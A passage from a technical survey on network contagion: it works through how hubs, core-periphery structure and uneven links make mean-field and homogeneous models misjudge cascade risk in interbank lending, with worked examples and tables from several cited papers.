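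The core also suffers when the periphery copies it, because the periphery then absorbs less of the shock. Lending between the groups leaves the combination θ_P × core average + ε × θ_C × periphery average unchanged, so the whole system eventually settles with a lasting loss equal to a fraction θ_P/(θ_P + ε × θ_C) of the original one. That fraction is 63% when θ_P = 1 and 98% when θ_P = 25.

Kley and colleagues also calculate the average time for a periphery bank's robustness to fall to zero, when it defaults, in the limit where the core average is a fixed number μ. For μ = 0.5, a bank that raises θ_P from 1 to 8.6 in response to the stronger noise keeps its average time to default at about 500 units, instead of about 5 without the change. If the core's average robustness falls by slightly more than 0.2, raising θ_P is the worse choice.

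The figure of 500 is valid only for a very large core. In a core of five banks, the common level follows a random walk, and with these settings its standard deviation after 500 units is about 1.9. A level that starts at 0.5 has an even chance of falling to zero within about 80 units. The limit removes this movement, even though it is the main danger over long periods for a periphery bank with strong ties to the core.

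### Five hubs and ten thousand followers

The size of the error is easiest to calculate in Fouque and Sun's lending model. Suppose five hubs and 10,000 followers all start at zero and obey

hubs: dXᵢ = a × (average of the other four hubs − Xᵢ) dt + σ dWᵢ,

followers: dYₖ = a × (average of the five hubs − Yₖ) dt + σ dWₖ.

Among themselves, the hubs are a system of five equal banks. With σ = 1, the formula from the previous section therefore gives the probability that the hub average falls to −0.7 by time 1:

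2Φ(−0.7 × √5) ≈ 12%.

This calculation does not use the number of followers. For 10,005 equal banks, the same formula gives a probability of less than 10^−1000 that the population average falls to −0.7.

When the hubs fall, the followers fall too. With a = 10, the correlation between any two followers at time 1 is 0.77, compared with 0.002 between any two banks in a population of 10,000 equal banks. In about 4.5% of cases, more than half of the followers are below −0.7 at time 1.

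| Number of hubs | Chance that the hub average falls to −0.7 by time 1 | Correlation between two followers | Chance that over half of the followers are below −0.7 at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.94 | 22% |
| 5 | 12% | 0.77 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.63 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.36 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 100 | 3 in a trillion | 0.15 | 2 in 100 trillion |

In this case, the homogeneous limit gets even the average loss wrong. It predicts that about 9 of the 10,000 followers are below −0.7 at time 1, but the true expected number is about 680. In the examples with a hundred agents, each agent's failure rate was given. Here the analyst has to derive it from the model, and a follower's state varies more than the limit predicts because the hubs' movements carry over to it.

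An analyst who records the network accurately but then assumes independence still misses the risk. Because every row of the true matrix sums to 1, the independent members that Lacker and colleagues construct from it follow the same equation as in an equal population. Each hub then fluctuates separately around zero, and the chance that the average of the five hubs reaches −0.7 is less than one in a billion. An analyst who keeps the dependence between members but evens out the network gets the formula for 10,005 equal banks, which also puts the risk at practically zero. A correct estimate has to include both the hubs' weight and their actual, random movements.

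### Keeping the strong links

A model can include the hubs' movements without tracking every interaction. Chong and Klüppelberg divide the interaction matrix into a "core" of strong links and a "periphery" of weak ones. In their partial mean field, each member responds to the actual states of its strongly linked contacts and the expected states of its weakly linked ones. In the five-hub example, this means simulating the hubs and then treating the followers as independent once the hubs' paths are known. The result is exact because the example has no weak links to average.

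The method classifies links, rather than members, as strong or weak. One member can have both kinds, so the method also works for networks with several tiers and no fixed list of core members. For instance, an agent might depend heavily on one model provider and only slightly on each of a hundred websites.

Chong and Klüppelberg bound the approximation error by a sum of twelve terms. In a population of N equally influential members, the sum shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but in general it need not approach zero. The effects of weak links average out only if the linked members move mostly independently, which shared noise prevents.

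A hub can cause the same problem indirectly. Suppose each follower gives half its weight to the hub average and half to the average of all 10,000 followers. Every link between two followers is tiny, so the partial mean field replaces the followers' average with its expected value, which is zero. If the hubs fall to −0.7 and stay there, this approximation predicts that the followers settle around −0.35. They actually settle around −0.7, because part of the hubs' influence reaches each follower through thousands of weak links to other followers, which are all declining too.

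Chong and Klüppelberg rule out this indirect effect if either the hubs directly influence only a small part of the periphery or each member responds to only a few periphery members. Networks that grow by preferential attachment, in which new links tend to go to members that already have many, can meet the second condition. If neither condition holds, an analyst can replace the followers' overall average with their average given the hubs' paths. Earlier work on populations with one dominant agent takes this approach and proves that the minor agents become independent of one another once the dominant agent's path is known.

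Chong and Klüppelberg also prove a large-deviation result, which describes how quickly the probability of a large gap between the true system and the partial mean field declines as the system grows. They express this rate as the solution of an optimisation problem and have no explicit formula for it, whereas the two-state model of Garnier and colleagues has a simple exponent.

Their warning about the empirical distribution, which records the share of the population in each state, applies to monitoring as well as to theory. In a population of equals, if this distribution converges to a fixed limit, the members become independent. This inference fails with hubs, because a fixed number of core members makes up a vanishing share of the population but may still have a large impact. Suppose all five hubs suddenly fall from 0 to −0.7. The average over all 10,005 members immediately changes by only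 0.00035, and a chart of the whole population looks normal until the followers begin to move.

### Limits by type of member

Another approach sorts members into types and takes the limit as the number of members of each type grows. Feinstein and Sojmark (2019), in *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model*, connect this kind of limit to the balance sheets of individual banks. Their later paper, *Dynamic Default Contagion in Heterogeneous Interbank Systems*, gives each bank a score u for how central it is as a borrower and a score v for how central it is as a lender. The debt of bank i to bank j is proportional to uᵢ × vⱼ. One pair of scores per bank is enough to produce a core and a periphery, and several pairs can represent further tiers. With one pair per bank, 2n numbers replace the n(n − 1) separate debts among n banks.

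To reach the limit, the paper replaces every bank with p randomly sampled copies, divides the size of each debt by p, and lets p grow. This preserves who owes whom and the differences between types in assets, volatility and debts. But it also turns each hub into many small hubs, each with its own noise. If we replace each of the five hubs above with twenty copies, the chance that the average of the resulting 100 hubs falls to −0.7 drops from 12% to 3 in a trillion, and it is zero in the limit.

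Noise that all banks share remains in the limit. Feinstein and Sojmark split each bank's noise into an individual part and a common part weighted by ρ. If the five hubs have ρ = 0.3, the true chance that their average falls to −0.7 is 18%. The limit by type gives 2%, because it includes the common noise but averages away the hubs' individual noise. An analyst who adds a common shock to a model with types may therefore still underestimate the risk from a handful of hubs by a factor of nine.

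Feinstein and Sojmark point out that debts between institutions become infinitesimal in the limit, so one can no longer speak meaningfully of an individual bank's default. The model can estimate the damage if 10% of the core fails, but not if one particular bank does. Limits by type therefore suit a fleet with thousands of agents of a few kinds better than one whose main risk is a single provider.

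### Graphon limits

A graphon extends types to a continuous range. Each member has a position between 0 and 1, and a function G(u, v), whose values also lie between 0 and 1, gives the strength of interaction between members at positions u and v. In a population of N, the corresponding entry of the interaction matrix is G(u, v)/N. For example, a network with two equal communities might have G = 1 within each community and G = 0.2 between them. As the population grows, the matrix samples the same function more finely.

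Grass (2026), in *Quantitative Large Population Limit for Non Exchangeable Diffusions in Fisher Information*, measures how fast such a population approaches its limit. The limit has one independent member for each position, who responds to the expected behaviour at all other positions, weighted by G. Under smoothness conditions, Grass proves that the departure from independence for k members is at most of order k²/N², as in a population of equals. The bound holds for both relative entropy and Fisher information, which compares the slopes of two distributions as well as their values.

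Replacing one graphon with another adds a second error. Grass bounds this error by the square of the largest total absolute change in any single member's ties. The more common measure, the cut norm, is the largest difference between the two graphons in the total strength of ties between any two sets of positions. The choice of measure matters for random networks. If a coin flip decides whether each pair of members has a link, the network approaches the constant graphon G = 0.5 in the cut norm as it grows. By Grass's measure, it stays about 0.5 away at any size, since every tie is either 0 or 1. Grass's estimate therefore does not justify replacing that network with its average, although other theorems do.

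Graphons keep large-scale structure, such as communities that each make up a fixed share of the population, but lose individual hubs. Since G is at most 1, no tie can be stronger than 1/N, but a follower's tie to each of the five hubs has strength 0.2. To represent these ties in a population of 10,005, G would have to be about 2,000 on five strips with a combined width of 0.0005. As the population grew, G would increase without limit on these strips, and their width would shrink toward zero.

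Sparse networks, in which each member has a bounded number of contacts, need a different kind of limit. For these, Lacker and colleagues refer to a theory called local weak convergence, which describes a typical member together with its surrounding network, so neighbours remain dependent in the limit.

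## Default cascades on uneven credit networks

Lending between banks usually forms a sparse network, in which a single loan can be a sizeable part of the lender's balance sheet no matter how many banks there are. Models of default contagion therefore track losses from bank to bank.

### What a default costs the creditors

When a bank cannot repay its debts, the banks that lent to it lose money. If a lender's loss exceeds its capital (its assets minus its debts), it becomes insolvent too, and its own lenders lose money in turn. These losses often arrive suddenly. Loans between banks have no market price, so lenders in *Dynamic Default Contagion in Heterogeneous Interbank Systems* value them in full until the borrower defaults.

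Banks also owe money in circles, so what one bank can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solve for all payments at once. Each bank i pays

pᵢ = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its outside assets + what the other banks pay it).

Feinstein and Sojmark identify four rules behind this equation: banks pay creditors before shareholders, no bank pays more than it owes, creditors share any shortfall in proportion to their claims, and default itself destroys no value.

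Suppose A owes 60 to B and 40 to C, B owes 60 to C, and C owes 20 to A. Their outside assets are 30, 20 and 10. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm starts by assuming that everyone pays in full:

- A would have 30 + 20 = 50, but it owes 100, so it defaults. B and C appear solvent.
- A pays out its 50, of which B gets 30 and C gets 20. B now has 20 + 30 = 50 and owes 60, so it defaults as well.
- B pays its 50 to C. C has 10 + 20 + 50 = 80, easily covers its debt of 20, and the algorithm stops.

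The payments are 50, 50 and 20. With n banks, the algorithm takes at most n rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one default.

A's shortfall of 50 does not grow as it spreads. Compared with full repayment by everyone, B's shareholders lose 20 and C's lose 30. B received 30 less than A owed it, but its capital absorbed 20 of that, so it passed on a loss of only 10.

Eisenberg and Noe prove that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions. There can be more than one if, for example, two banks owe each other 10 and own nothing else, because it is consistent for both to pay in full or for neither to pay anything. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), adopts the convention that no bank pays if none has outside assets, and proves that every system then has exactly one solution.

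The rule that default destroys no value is optimistic in the short run. Bankruptcy proceedings can take months or years, and creditors do not have the money in the meantime. If defaulting banks in the example pay nothing, C also fails, because it has 10 and owes 20. Buyers at an auction three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 valued its bonds at 8.625% of face value, according to *Managing Default Contagion in Inhomogeneous Financial Networks* (Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues, 2016).

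### Banks that a single default can topple

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, assume that creditors recover nothing from a failed bank. This makes the model a threshold model, in which a bank fails when losses on its loans use up its capital. In their simulations, every bank has capital of 4 and assets of 100, of which 20 are loans to other banks, divided equally among its borrowers.

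Gai and Kapadia call a bank "vulnerable" if the default of one borrower is enough to make it fail. A bank with capital of 4 and four borrowers loses 5 when one of them defaults, so it fails. With five borrowers it loses 4 and still fails, because the model's solvency condition requires capital above zero. With six it loses 3.3 and survives.

At the start of a cascade in a large random network, defaults are so rare that hardly any bank has two failed borrowers, so only vulnerable banks, those that can fail when a single borrower defaults, can pass the cascade on. The branching ratio R is the average number of further failures that one failure causes at this stage. If R is below 1, each round of failures is on average smaller than the last and the cascade dies out. If R is above 1, the cascade can reach a sizeable fraction of the network, though it may still die out early by chance.

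### The bank at the end of a link

R depends on what kind of bank a default reaches. A bank that lends to many others is more likely to be among a defaulting bank's creditors. Suppose nine banks have one borrower each and a tenth has eleven. The average is 2 borrowers per bank. But the tenth bank made 11 of the 20 loans, so a loan picked at random leads to it 55% of the time. Lenders reached by picking loans at random have an average of (9 × 1 + 11 × 11)/20 = 6.5 borrowers.

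Let μ(j, k) be the share of banks with j borrowers and k creditors, z the average number of either, and v(j) the probability that a bank with j borrowers is vulnerable. (The two averages are equal because every loan has one borrower and one lender.) A random loan leads to a lender of type (j, k) with probability j × μ(j, k)/z. This lender fails with probability v(j) and then exposes k creditors of its own. Adding up over all types gives

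R = sum over j and k of j × k × μ(j, k) × v(j) / z.

In an Erdős–Rényi network, where links arise independently and with equal probability, a bank's numbers of borrowers and creditors are independent and approximately follow a Poisson distribution. With the balance sheets above, R is about 1.9 when banks have 2 borrowers on average, 2.5 when they have 4, and 0.8 when they have 8. R exceeds 1 when the average is between about 1 and 7.5. It is lower outside this range because banks have too few links when the average is small and too few banks are vulnerable when it is large.

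Gai and Kapadia distinguish default contagion from an epidemic because an extra borrower makes each of a bank's loans smaller as well as exposing it to another possible default, whereas an extra contact only adds a way to catch the disease. Whether one default makes a bank fail also depends on whether its other borrowers have failed, while in most epidemic models an infected neighbour is equally dangerous whatever the health of the others.

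In simulations of 1,000 banks, each run wiped out the outside assets of one bank chosen at random, and a cascade counted as systemic if more than 5% of banks defaulted. The probability of a systemic cascade peaked at about 0.8, when banks had an average of 3 to 4 borrowers each. When the average exceeded 8, systemic cascades occurred in at most 5 of 1,000 simulations, but every bank failed in each of them. A bank with eight borrowers survives the first borrower's default but fails at the second, so a cascade that has started can also bring down banks that would survive a single default.

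The expected loss from systemic cascades in these well-connected networks is therefore at most 0.5% of banks. Gai and Kapadia note that such rare, very large events fall in a region that looks harmless on a chart of expected defaults. In the Bank of England version, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), they conclude from the financial crisis that the system's success in withstanding fairly large shocks before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future robustness.

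A fall in every bank's capital can bring a safe network back into the window. If the same banks had capital of 3 instead of 4, one default would make any bank with up to six borrowers fail, and R for an average of 8 borrowers would rise from 0.8 to about 1.5. Gai and Kapadia also assume that failed banks quickly sell their outside assets, at prices that fall by 10% once a tenth of the system's assets is on the market. These sales widen the window and make cascades larger.

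### Three networks with the same average

The effect of uneven links is clearest without balance sheets. Suppose every link works in both directions, and a failure passes along each link with probability 0.2, independently of the other links. A node's degree, k, is its number of links. A random link leads to a node of degree k with a probability proportional to k. That node has k − 1 other links through which it can pass the failure on, so

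R = 0.2 × (mean of k² − mean of k) / (mean of k).

The table applies the formula to three large random networks, all with an average degree of 4.

| Network | R | Outcome of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has 4 links | 0.6 | 3 failures on average, including the first |
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.8 | 5 failures on average, including the first |
| 95% of nodes have 2 links, 5% have 42 | 4.4 | Dies out, or reaches about 26% of nodes |

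In the third network, one node in twenty is a hub, but 52.5% of links lead to a hub. On average, a node with 2 links passes a failure to 0.2 further nodes, and a hub passes it to 8.2. Weighting these by the share of links that lead to each type gives an average of 0.475 × 0.2 + 0.525 × 8.2 = 4.4.

The size of a large outbreak follows from a similar calculation. Let u be the probability that a particular link brings a node no failure. Either the link does not transmit, or the node at its other end escapes failure through all of its own other links:

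u = 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.475 × u + 0.525 × u⁴¹).

The solution for u below 1 is about 0.885. A node with 2 links avoids failure with probability u², so about 22% of these nodes fail. A hub avoids failure with probability u⁴², so more than 99% of hubs fail. In total, 26% of the network fails, and four fifths of the failed nodes are not hubs.

The same percentages also give the chance that a failure starting at a given node becomes a large outbreak, which is 22% for a node with 2 links and close to 100% for a hub.

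### One average for each class

This calculation is still a kind of mean-field approximation, because all nodes of the same degree share one failure probability. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani introduced the approach to epidemics on uneven networks in 2001. In its usual form, the infected share iₖ of the nodes with degree k changes at the rate

−iₖ + β × k × (1 − iₖ) × Θ,

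where β is the transmission rate relative to the rate of recovery, and Θ is the probability that a random link leads to an infected node. Nodes with more links count for more in Θ, which is the sum over all degrees of k × pₖ × iₖ, divided by the mean degree, where pₖ is the share of nodes with degree k.

To see when an infection grows from a very small start, we can drop the factor (1 − iₖ), multiply each equation by k × pₖ/(mean degree) and add them up. Θ then changes at the rate

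Θ × (β × mean of k² / mean of k − 1).

A default cascade grows if β exceeds the mean of k divided by the mean of k², the threshold given in the first section. In the third network this threshold is 4/92, or about 0.043, but an approximation that uses only the average of 4 links puts it at 0.25. When β is between these two values, that approximation wrongly predicts that the cascade won't grow. Using two averages, one for nodes with 2 links and one for hubs, corrects this error.

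This version allows an infection to return along the link it came from, so it uses the mean of k² instead of the mean of k² minus the mean of k. The change matters little where hubs dominate. With a transmission probability of 0.2, R would be 4.6 instead of 4.4 in the third network, but 0.8 instead of 0.6 when every node has 4 links.

The class averages still treat a node's neighbours as independent. This causes little error in a large random network, because two neighbours rarely have another short path between them. The error would be larger for a group of banks that lend mainly to one another.

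### The final size of a default cascade

*Resilience to contagion in financial networks* (Amini, Cont and Minca, 2011) proves a theorem that makes this kind of calculation rigorous for banks. Earlier work on uneven networks often relied on heuristic mean-field arguments or assumed that a bank's loans were all the same size. In this model, each bank has its own number of borrowers and creditors, its own capital and its own loan sizes, and who lends to whom is otherwise random.

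When loans differ in size, the number of defaults that a bank can survive depends on their order. A bank with capital of 10 and loans of 12, 4 and 3 fails at once if the largest borrower defaults first, but survives two defaults if the smaller borrowers default first. Amini and colleagues therefore consider every possible order and calculate the fraction of cases in which a bank fails at the first, second or later default among its borrowers.

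The theorem uses a probability π that the borrower behind a randomly chosen loan has defaulted by the end of the cascade. For a lender with j borrowers, the number of defaults among them follows a binomial distribution, as if each had defaulted independently with probability π, and this gives the lender's own probability of default. Lenders are also borrowers, so the average of these probabilities over all banks, weighted by each bank's number of creditors, must equal π. The smallest solution of this equation is the correct one, provided that it is stable, meaning that a small change in π changes the weighted average by a smaller amount. As the network grows, the final share of banks that default approaches the unweighted average.

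The result requires the average squared numbers of borrowers and creditors to stay bounded as the network grows.

Amini and colleagues call a loan a "contagious link" if the loss on it would exceed the lender's capital. They define the resilience of a network as

1 − sum over j and k of j × k × μ(j, k) × p₁(j, k) / z,

where p₁(j, k) is the probability that a bank with j borrowers and k creditors fails at its first default. The sum is the branching ratio R again, so resilience is 1 − R. If it is positive, the final share of defaults is negligible whenever the initial share is small enough. If it is negative, contagious links tie a positive fraction of the banks together so closely that the default of any one of them can topple all the others in the group.

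Three of their examples show that the average number of links does not reliably indicate how resilient a network is. Each bank's loans are all the same size, and its capital is at least a third but less than half of the loans' total value. One default therefore causes a bank with one or two borrowers to default, but not a bank with three or more. Within each network, all banks have the same number of creditors. The values in the last column follow from their formula for small shocks.

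| Numbers of borrowers | Average | Resilience | Final defaults per initial default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the banks each have 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Two thirds have 1, one third have 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| All have 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Because the formula multiplies j by k, R also depends on which banks have the most creditors. Suppose half of the banks have 2 borrowers, which makes them vulnerable, and the other half have 4. Suppose also that half have 5 creditors and half have 1, so banks average 3 borrowers and 3 creditors. If the vulnerable banks have 5 creditors each, R is 1.67 and a single default can start a large cascade. If they have 1 each, R is 0.33 and cascades stay small. The distribution of borrowers per bank and the distribution of creditors per bank are the same in both cases.

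The size of a cascade also depends on the creditors of the bank that fails first. For small shocks, the expected number of additional defaults is proportional to the number of those creditors.

Amini and colleagues tested the theorem at a realistic size by simulating a network of 10,000 banks with very uneven links and loan sizes, modelled on Brazilian data from June 2007. They let 0.1% of the banks default at random and varied each bank's capital relative to its loans to other banks. The number of final defaults per initial default agreed well with the theory and rose steeply once capital fell below the level at which resilience reaches zero.

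This network, in which both links and loan sizes were uneven, was less resilient than two others with the same average number of links. One had the same uneven links but loans of equal size, and the other was an Erdős–Rényi network with equal loans. The ranking is specific to this example, since uneven links can also protect a network under other conditions.

Positive resilience guarantees safety only against small shocks. Suppose every bank has 4 borrowers and 4 creditors and fails when two of its borrowers default. There are no contagious links, so resilience has its highest possible value, 1. The theorem's equation for the final share of defaults, π, is then

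π = ε + (1 − ε) × (probability that at least 2 of 4 borrowers default),

where ε is the initial share. If 5% of the banks default at the start, just under 10% have defaulted at the end. If 5.2% default at the start, practically all of them fail. The network is perfectly even, and nothing in its resilience measure hints at the collapse.

### When the largest hubs have no typical size

The requirement that the average squared number of links stay bounded excludes some of the most uneven networks. In many banking systems, the share of banks with more than x links falls roughly as a power of x. If it falls slowly enough, the average number of links levels off as the network grows, but the average squared number keeps rising because larger and larger hubs appear. The number of links is then said to have infinite variance.

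If a failure passes along each link with a fixed probability, infinite variance removes the threshold. The mean of k² grows without limit, so R eventually exceeds 1 however small that probability is. Banks seem better protected, because a regulator can forbid contagious links, and so reduce R to zero, by requiring each bank to hold enough capital to survive the default of its largest borrower.

Detering and colleagues show that this protection is not enough. They extend a theorem about threshold cascades from Detering, Meyer-Brandis and Panagiotou (2015), *Bootstrap Percolation in Directed Inhomogeneous Random Graphs*, which allows infinite variance, by adding capital and loans of different sizes. They call a system resilient if the final damage approaches zero as the initial shock does. It is non-resilient if every shock that hits a positive fraction of banks, however small, causes at least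 some fixed amount of damage.

In the main simulation by Detering and colleagues, the numbers of borrowers and creditors per bank follow power laws estimated from Brazilian data for November 2008. The exponents are 2.132 for borrowers and 2.8861 for creditors. Both are below 3, so both distributions have infinite variance. The banks with the most borrowers also have the most creditors. Every bank survives one default among its borrowers and fails at the second. When 1% of the banks default at random, the theory predicts that about 84.5% eventually fail. The simulation covered 100 networks of each size, and every network with at least 500 banks had a large cascade.

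The mechanism depends on the largest lenders. Lending to thousands of borrowers makes each loan tiny, but it doesn't protect a bank whose capital covers only one or two of those loans. If the borrowers behind 0.1% of all loans default, a bank with about 2,000 borrowers has two bad loans on average, which is enough to make it default too. In a very large network of this kind, only about 1 bank in 2,300 lends so widely, but these banks owe about 2.6% of all loans between banks. Once they default, a bank with about 76 borrowers has two bad loans on average, and banks with at least that many borrowers owe about 15% of the loans.

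The 84.5% figure alone does not show that uneven links are worse. The simulated banks average about 18 borrowers each. For comparison, the same equations can be solved for an Erdős–Rényi network with this average and the same rule that a bank fails when a second borrower defaults.

| Banks that default at the start | Final share, uneven network | Final share, Erdős–Rényi network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 84% | about 0.13% |
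| 1% | about 84.5% | practically 100% |

A 1% shock does more damage in the even network, because almost all of its banks have many borrowers, while many banks in the uneven network have only a few and some of those avoid default. But the even network contains any shock below about 0.16%, and the uneven one has no such threshold in the limit of a very large network. An analyst who modeled the uneven network as an even one would therefore overestimate the damage from a 1% shock and miss almost all of the damage from a shock below the threshold.

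### A capital rule for large lenders

The remedy that Detering and colleagues derive is to make large lenders survive more defaults. Let w be a bank's weight, which is proportional to its expected number of borrowers, and let τ(w) be the number of defaults that topples it. If every bank survives at least one default, the system is resilient as long as, for large w,

τ(w) > α × w^γ,

where α and γ depend on the power laws. For the Brazilian exponents they are about 2.13 and 0.468. If both exponents are above 3, so that the variances are finite, it is enough that each bank survives the default of any one borrower.

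The value of γ comes from the mechanism above. When a small share s of loans goes bad and τ stays at 2, the banks that fail next owe a share of all loans proportional to s^0.532. This is much larger than s, so the cascade accelerates. If τ grows as w^0.468, only much larger banks fail, and the share they owe becomes proportional to s. The cascade then shrinks if α is large enough. The rule is exact in this sense when the largest lenders are also the largest borrowers, as in the simulations. If banks' lending and borrowing are less closely related, less capital may be enough.

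The rule needs a margin because a real shock hits more than a vanishing fraction of banks. To contain a 1% shock, Detering and colleagues raise both numbers by 8.39%, to 2.31 and 0.507. This gives the following requirements in their simulated network.

| Expected number of borrowers | Number of defaults that topples the bank | As a share of its borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7 | 33% |
| 213 | 23 | 11% |
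| 2,129 | 76 | 3.6% |

The largest lenders must be able to survive many more defaults than other lenders, but those defaults make up a smaller share of their borrowers. A bank can convert the rule into an amount of money by multiplying its required number of defaults by its average loan size, as long as the result also covers its largest loan. It needs only the two published numbers and its own list of borrowers, and does not have to know who lends to whom elsewhere. The requirement depends on the risk the bank takes on and does not account for the risk it poses to others.

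In simulations with unequal loan sizes and a 1% shock, final defaults under this rule never exceeded 2.33%. A more cautious version, which requires enough capital to cover a bank's largest loans instead of the same number of average ones, kept defaults below 1.4%. The average-based rule needed only about 61% as much total capital. When banks had just enough capital to survive the default of their largest borrower, some networks lost about 80% of their banks, and such collapses became more common as the networks grew.

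Detering and colleagues also simulated networks of a million banks and raised the capital requirements in small steps. At one step, the final share of banks in default dropped abruptly to about 1%, the size of the initial shock. They conclude that a single bank's default can determine whether the whole system collapses.

The rule depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real banking system. One is that the size of a loan can depend on the lender but not on the borrower. In a system with a strong core, loans to core banks may be systematically larger. Most of the simulations also start with defaults at randomly chosen banks. When the largest banks default first, the extra margin has to be about twice as large.

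Smaller networks need less capital than the limit suggests. With up to 10,000 banks and a random 1% shock, the simulated systems were resilient without the margin of 8.39%. With up to 2,000 banks, they mostly stayed resilient even when α and γ were 20% below their critical values. In a small network, the extremely large banks that drive the cascade may not exist, or the random shock may not reach them.

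## When unevenness lowers the risk, and what bank data show

A homogeneous model can understate or overstate contagion, depending on the transmission probability. At a probability of 0.2, large outbreaks occurred only in the most uneven of three networks with an average of 4 links per node. In that network, 5% of nodes have 42 links and the rest have 2. At higher probabilities, large outbreaks reached a smaller share of nodes in this network than in the two more even ones, as the table shows.

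| Transmission probability | Every node has 4 links | Erdős–Rényi network | 5% of nodes have 42 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no large outbreak | no large outbreak | 26% |
| 0.3 | no large outbreak | 31% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 64% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 88% | 70% |

At 0.6, almost every hub fails, but hubs make up only a twentieth of the network. A node with two links has a 0.56 probability of receiving no failure through each link, so about 31% of these nodes escape. In the Erdős–Rényi network, a typical node with four links escapes only 5% of the time.

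The branching ratio is still much higher in the network with hubs, 13.2 compared with 2.4, because hubs dominate the early growth of a cascade. The cascade's final reach depends more on the poorly connected majority.

### Nodes that fail at a share of their neighbours

In these examples one failed neighbour is equally dangerous to every node. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied nodes that fail once a certain fraction of their neighbours has failed. With a threshold of 0.18, one failed neighbour is enough to topple a node with up to five links, but a hub with 42 links fails only after eight of its neighbours have. As with Gai and Kapadia's banks, only nodes that a single failure can topple count towards the branching ratio. For links that work in both directions it is

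R = sum over k of k × (k − 1) × pₖ × v(k) / z,

where pₖ is the share of nodes with k links, v(k) the probability that one failed neighbour topples such a node, and z the average number of links.

| Network, average of 4 links | R, transmission probability 0.2 | R, threshold 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Every node has 4 links | 0.6 | 3 |
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 5% of nodes have 42 links | 4.4 | 0.48 |

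The threshold rule reverses the ranking. The hubs block cascades because a single failure cannot make them fail, and a two-link node that fails has only one other neighbour to pass the failure to. An analyst who replaced this network with an even one would predict large cascades, although a single failure cannot start one in the actual network.

Watts found the same effect in random networks. Networks in which the number of links per node follows a power law were much less vulnerable to random shocks than Erdős–Rényi networks with the same average number of links.

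Unequal thresholds have the opposite effect. In an Erdős–Rényi network where nodes average 8 links and all have a threshold of 0.18, R is 0.34. If half the nodes have a threshold of 0.08 and half 0.28, the average threshold is unchanged but R rises to 3.3. Watts explains that a node with a low threshold may still have many links through which to spread its failure, whereas a node that is fragile because it has few links cannot spread it far.

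Hubs remain dangerous when they fail first. In the 42-link network with a threshold of 0.18, a hub's failure causes about 38 other nodes to fail on average, compared with about 2 for a two-link node.

### A random bank or the best-connected one

Caccioli, Catanach and Farmer (2011), in *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion*, made this comparison using Gai and Kapadia's model and balance sheets. They ran 1,000 simulations of networks of 10,000 banks. Contagion was less likely in networks with power-law numbers of links than in Erdős–Rényi networks when a random bank failed first, but much more likely when the best-connected bank did. The share of banks that failed once contagion took hold was about the same in every case.

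Detering and colleagues' uneven networks, by contrast, collapsed after tiny random shocks. The results differ because the two models give the largest lenders different amounts of capital. In Detering and colleagues' main simulation, every bank failed at its second bad loan, however many loans it had made. In the model that Caccioli and colleagues used, capital is a fixed fraction of a bank's lending, so a bank with 100 equal loans fails only when 20 of them go bad.

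For the same reason, extra capital for hubs did little to prevent cascades. Caccioli and colleagues raised the capital of the best-connected 5% of banks from 4% to 6% of assets, and this prevented no more cascades than raising it for a random 5%. The best-connected bank usually failed late, after many others had failed.

In Caccioli and colleagues' model, unequal balance sheets made contagion more likely even after a random failure, because each bank lent more to its larger borrowers and was therefore less diversified. For example, a bank with capital of 4 and ten loans of 2 survives any single default. If one borrower instead owes 6 of the 20 lent, that borrower's default makes the bank fail. Here, extra capital for the largest 5% of banks did help. In networks with many links per bank, it more than halved the probability of contagion compared with giving the same increase to randomly chosen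 banks.

Contagion also depends on who lends to whom. In real banking networks, banks with few links tend to deal with banks that have many. Caccioli and colleagues rewired Erdős–Rényi networks to create this pattern without changing any bank's number of links. Contagion then occurred over a narrower range of average degrees, because well-connected banks stood between the fragile ones. When they linked fragile banks to one another instead, the range widened.

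### Small losses and large ones

The same network can also protect against shocks of one size and spread shocks of another. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves this for banks of equal size whose total debts to one another are also equal. In the model, each bank must pay outside creditors, such as depositors, before it pays other banks.

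Suppose ten banks owe one another large amounts and cannot raise cash by selling their long-term investments. Each has spare cash of 1 after paying its outside creditors, and one of them suffers a loss. The table shows how many banks default, including the bank that suffered the loss.

| Network | Loss of 9 | Loss of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank owes every other bank equally | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank owes only the next one in a ring | 8 | 10 |
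| Two separate groups of five, evenly linked inside | 5 | 5 |

After a loss of 9, the first bank uses its spare cash and is short by 8. In the fully linked network, the other nine banks lose about 0.9 each and survive. In the ring, the next bank takes the whole 8, absorbs 1 and passes on 7, and so on until the loss is used up. A loss of 11 exceeds the system's total spare cash, so spreading it evenly makes every bank fail. If the banks are split into two separate groups, the second group is unharmed, and the first bank's outside creditors bear part of the loss.

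A homogeneous mean field assumes a fully linked network. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, if the debts are large enough, no other network of this kind is safer as long as the loss is smaller than the system's total spare cash. When the loss is larger than that, no other network is more fragile. A homogeneous model therefore understates contagion from small shocks and overstates it from large ones, even though no bank in these networks is a hub.

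This reversal depends on default. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if banks affected one another linearly, positive and negative shocks would cancel in the same way in all these networks, and the ring would be as stable as the others. With debt, a bank pays no more than it owes when it does well, but may pay less when it does badly.

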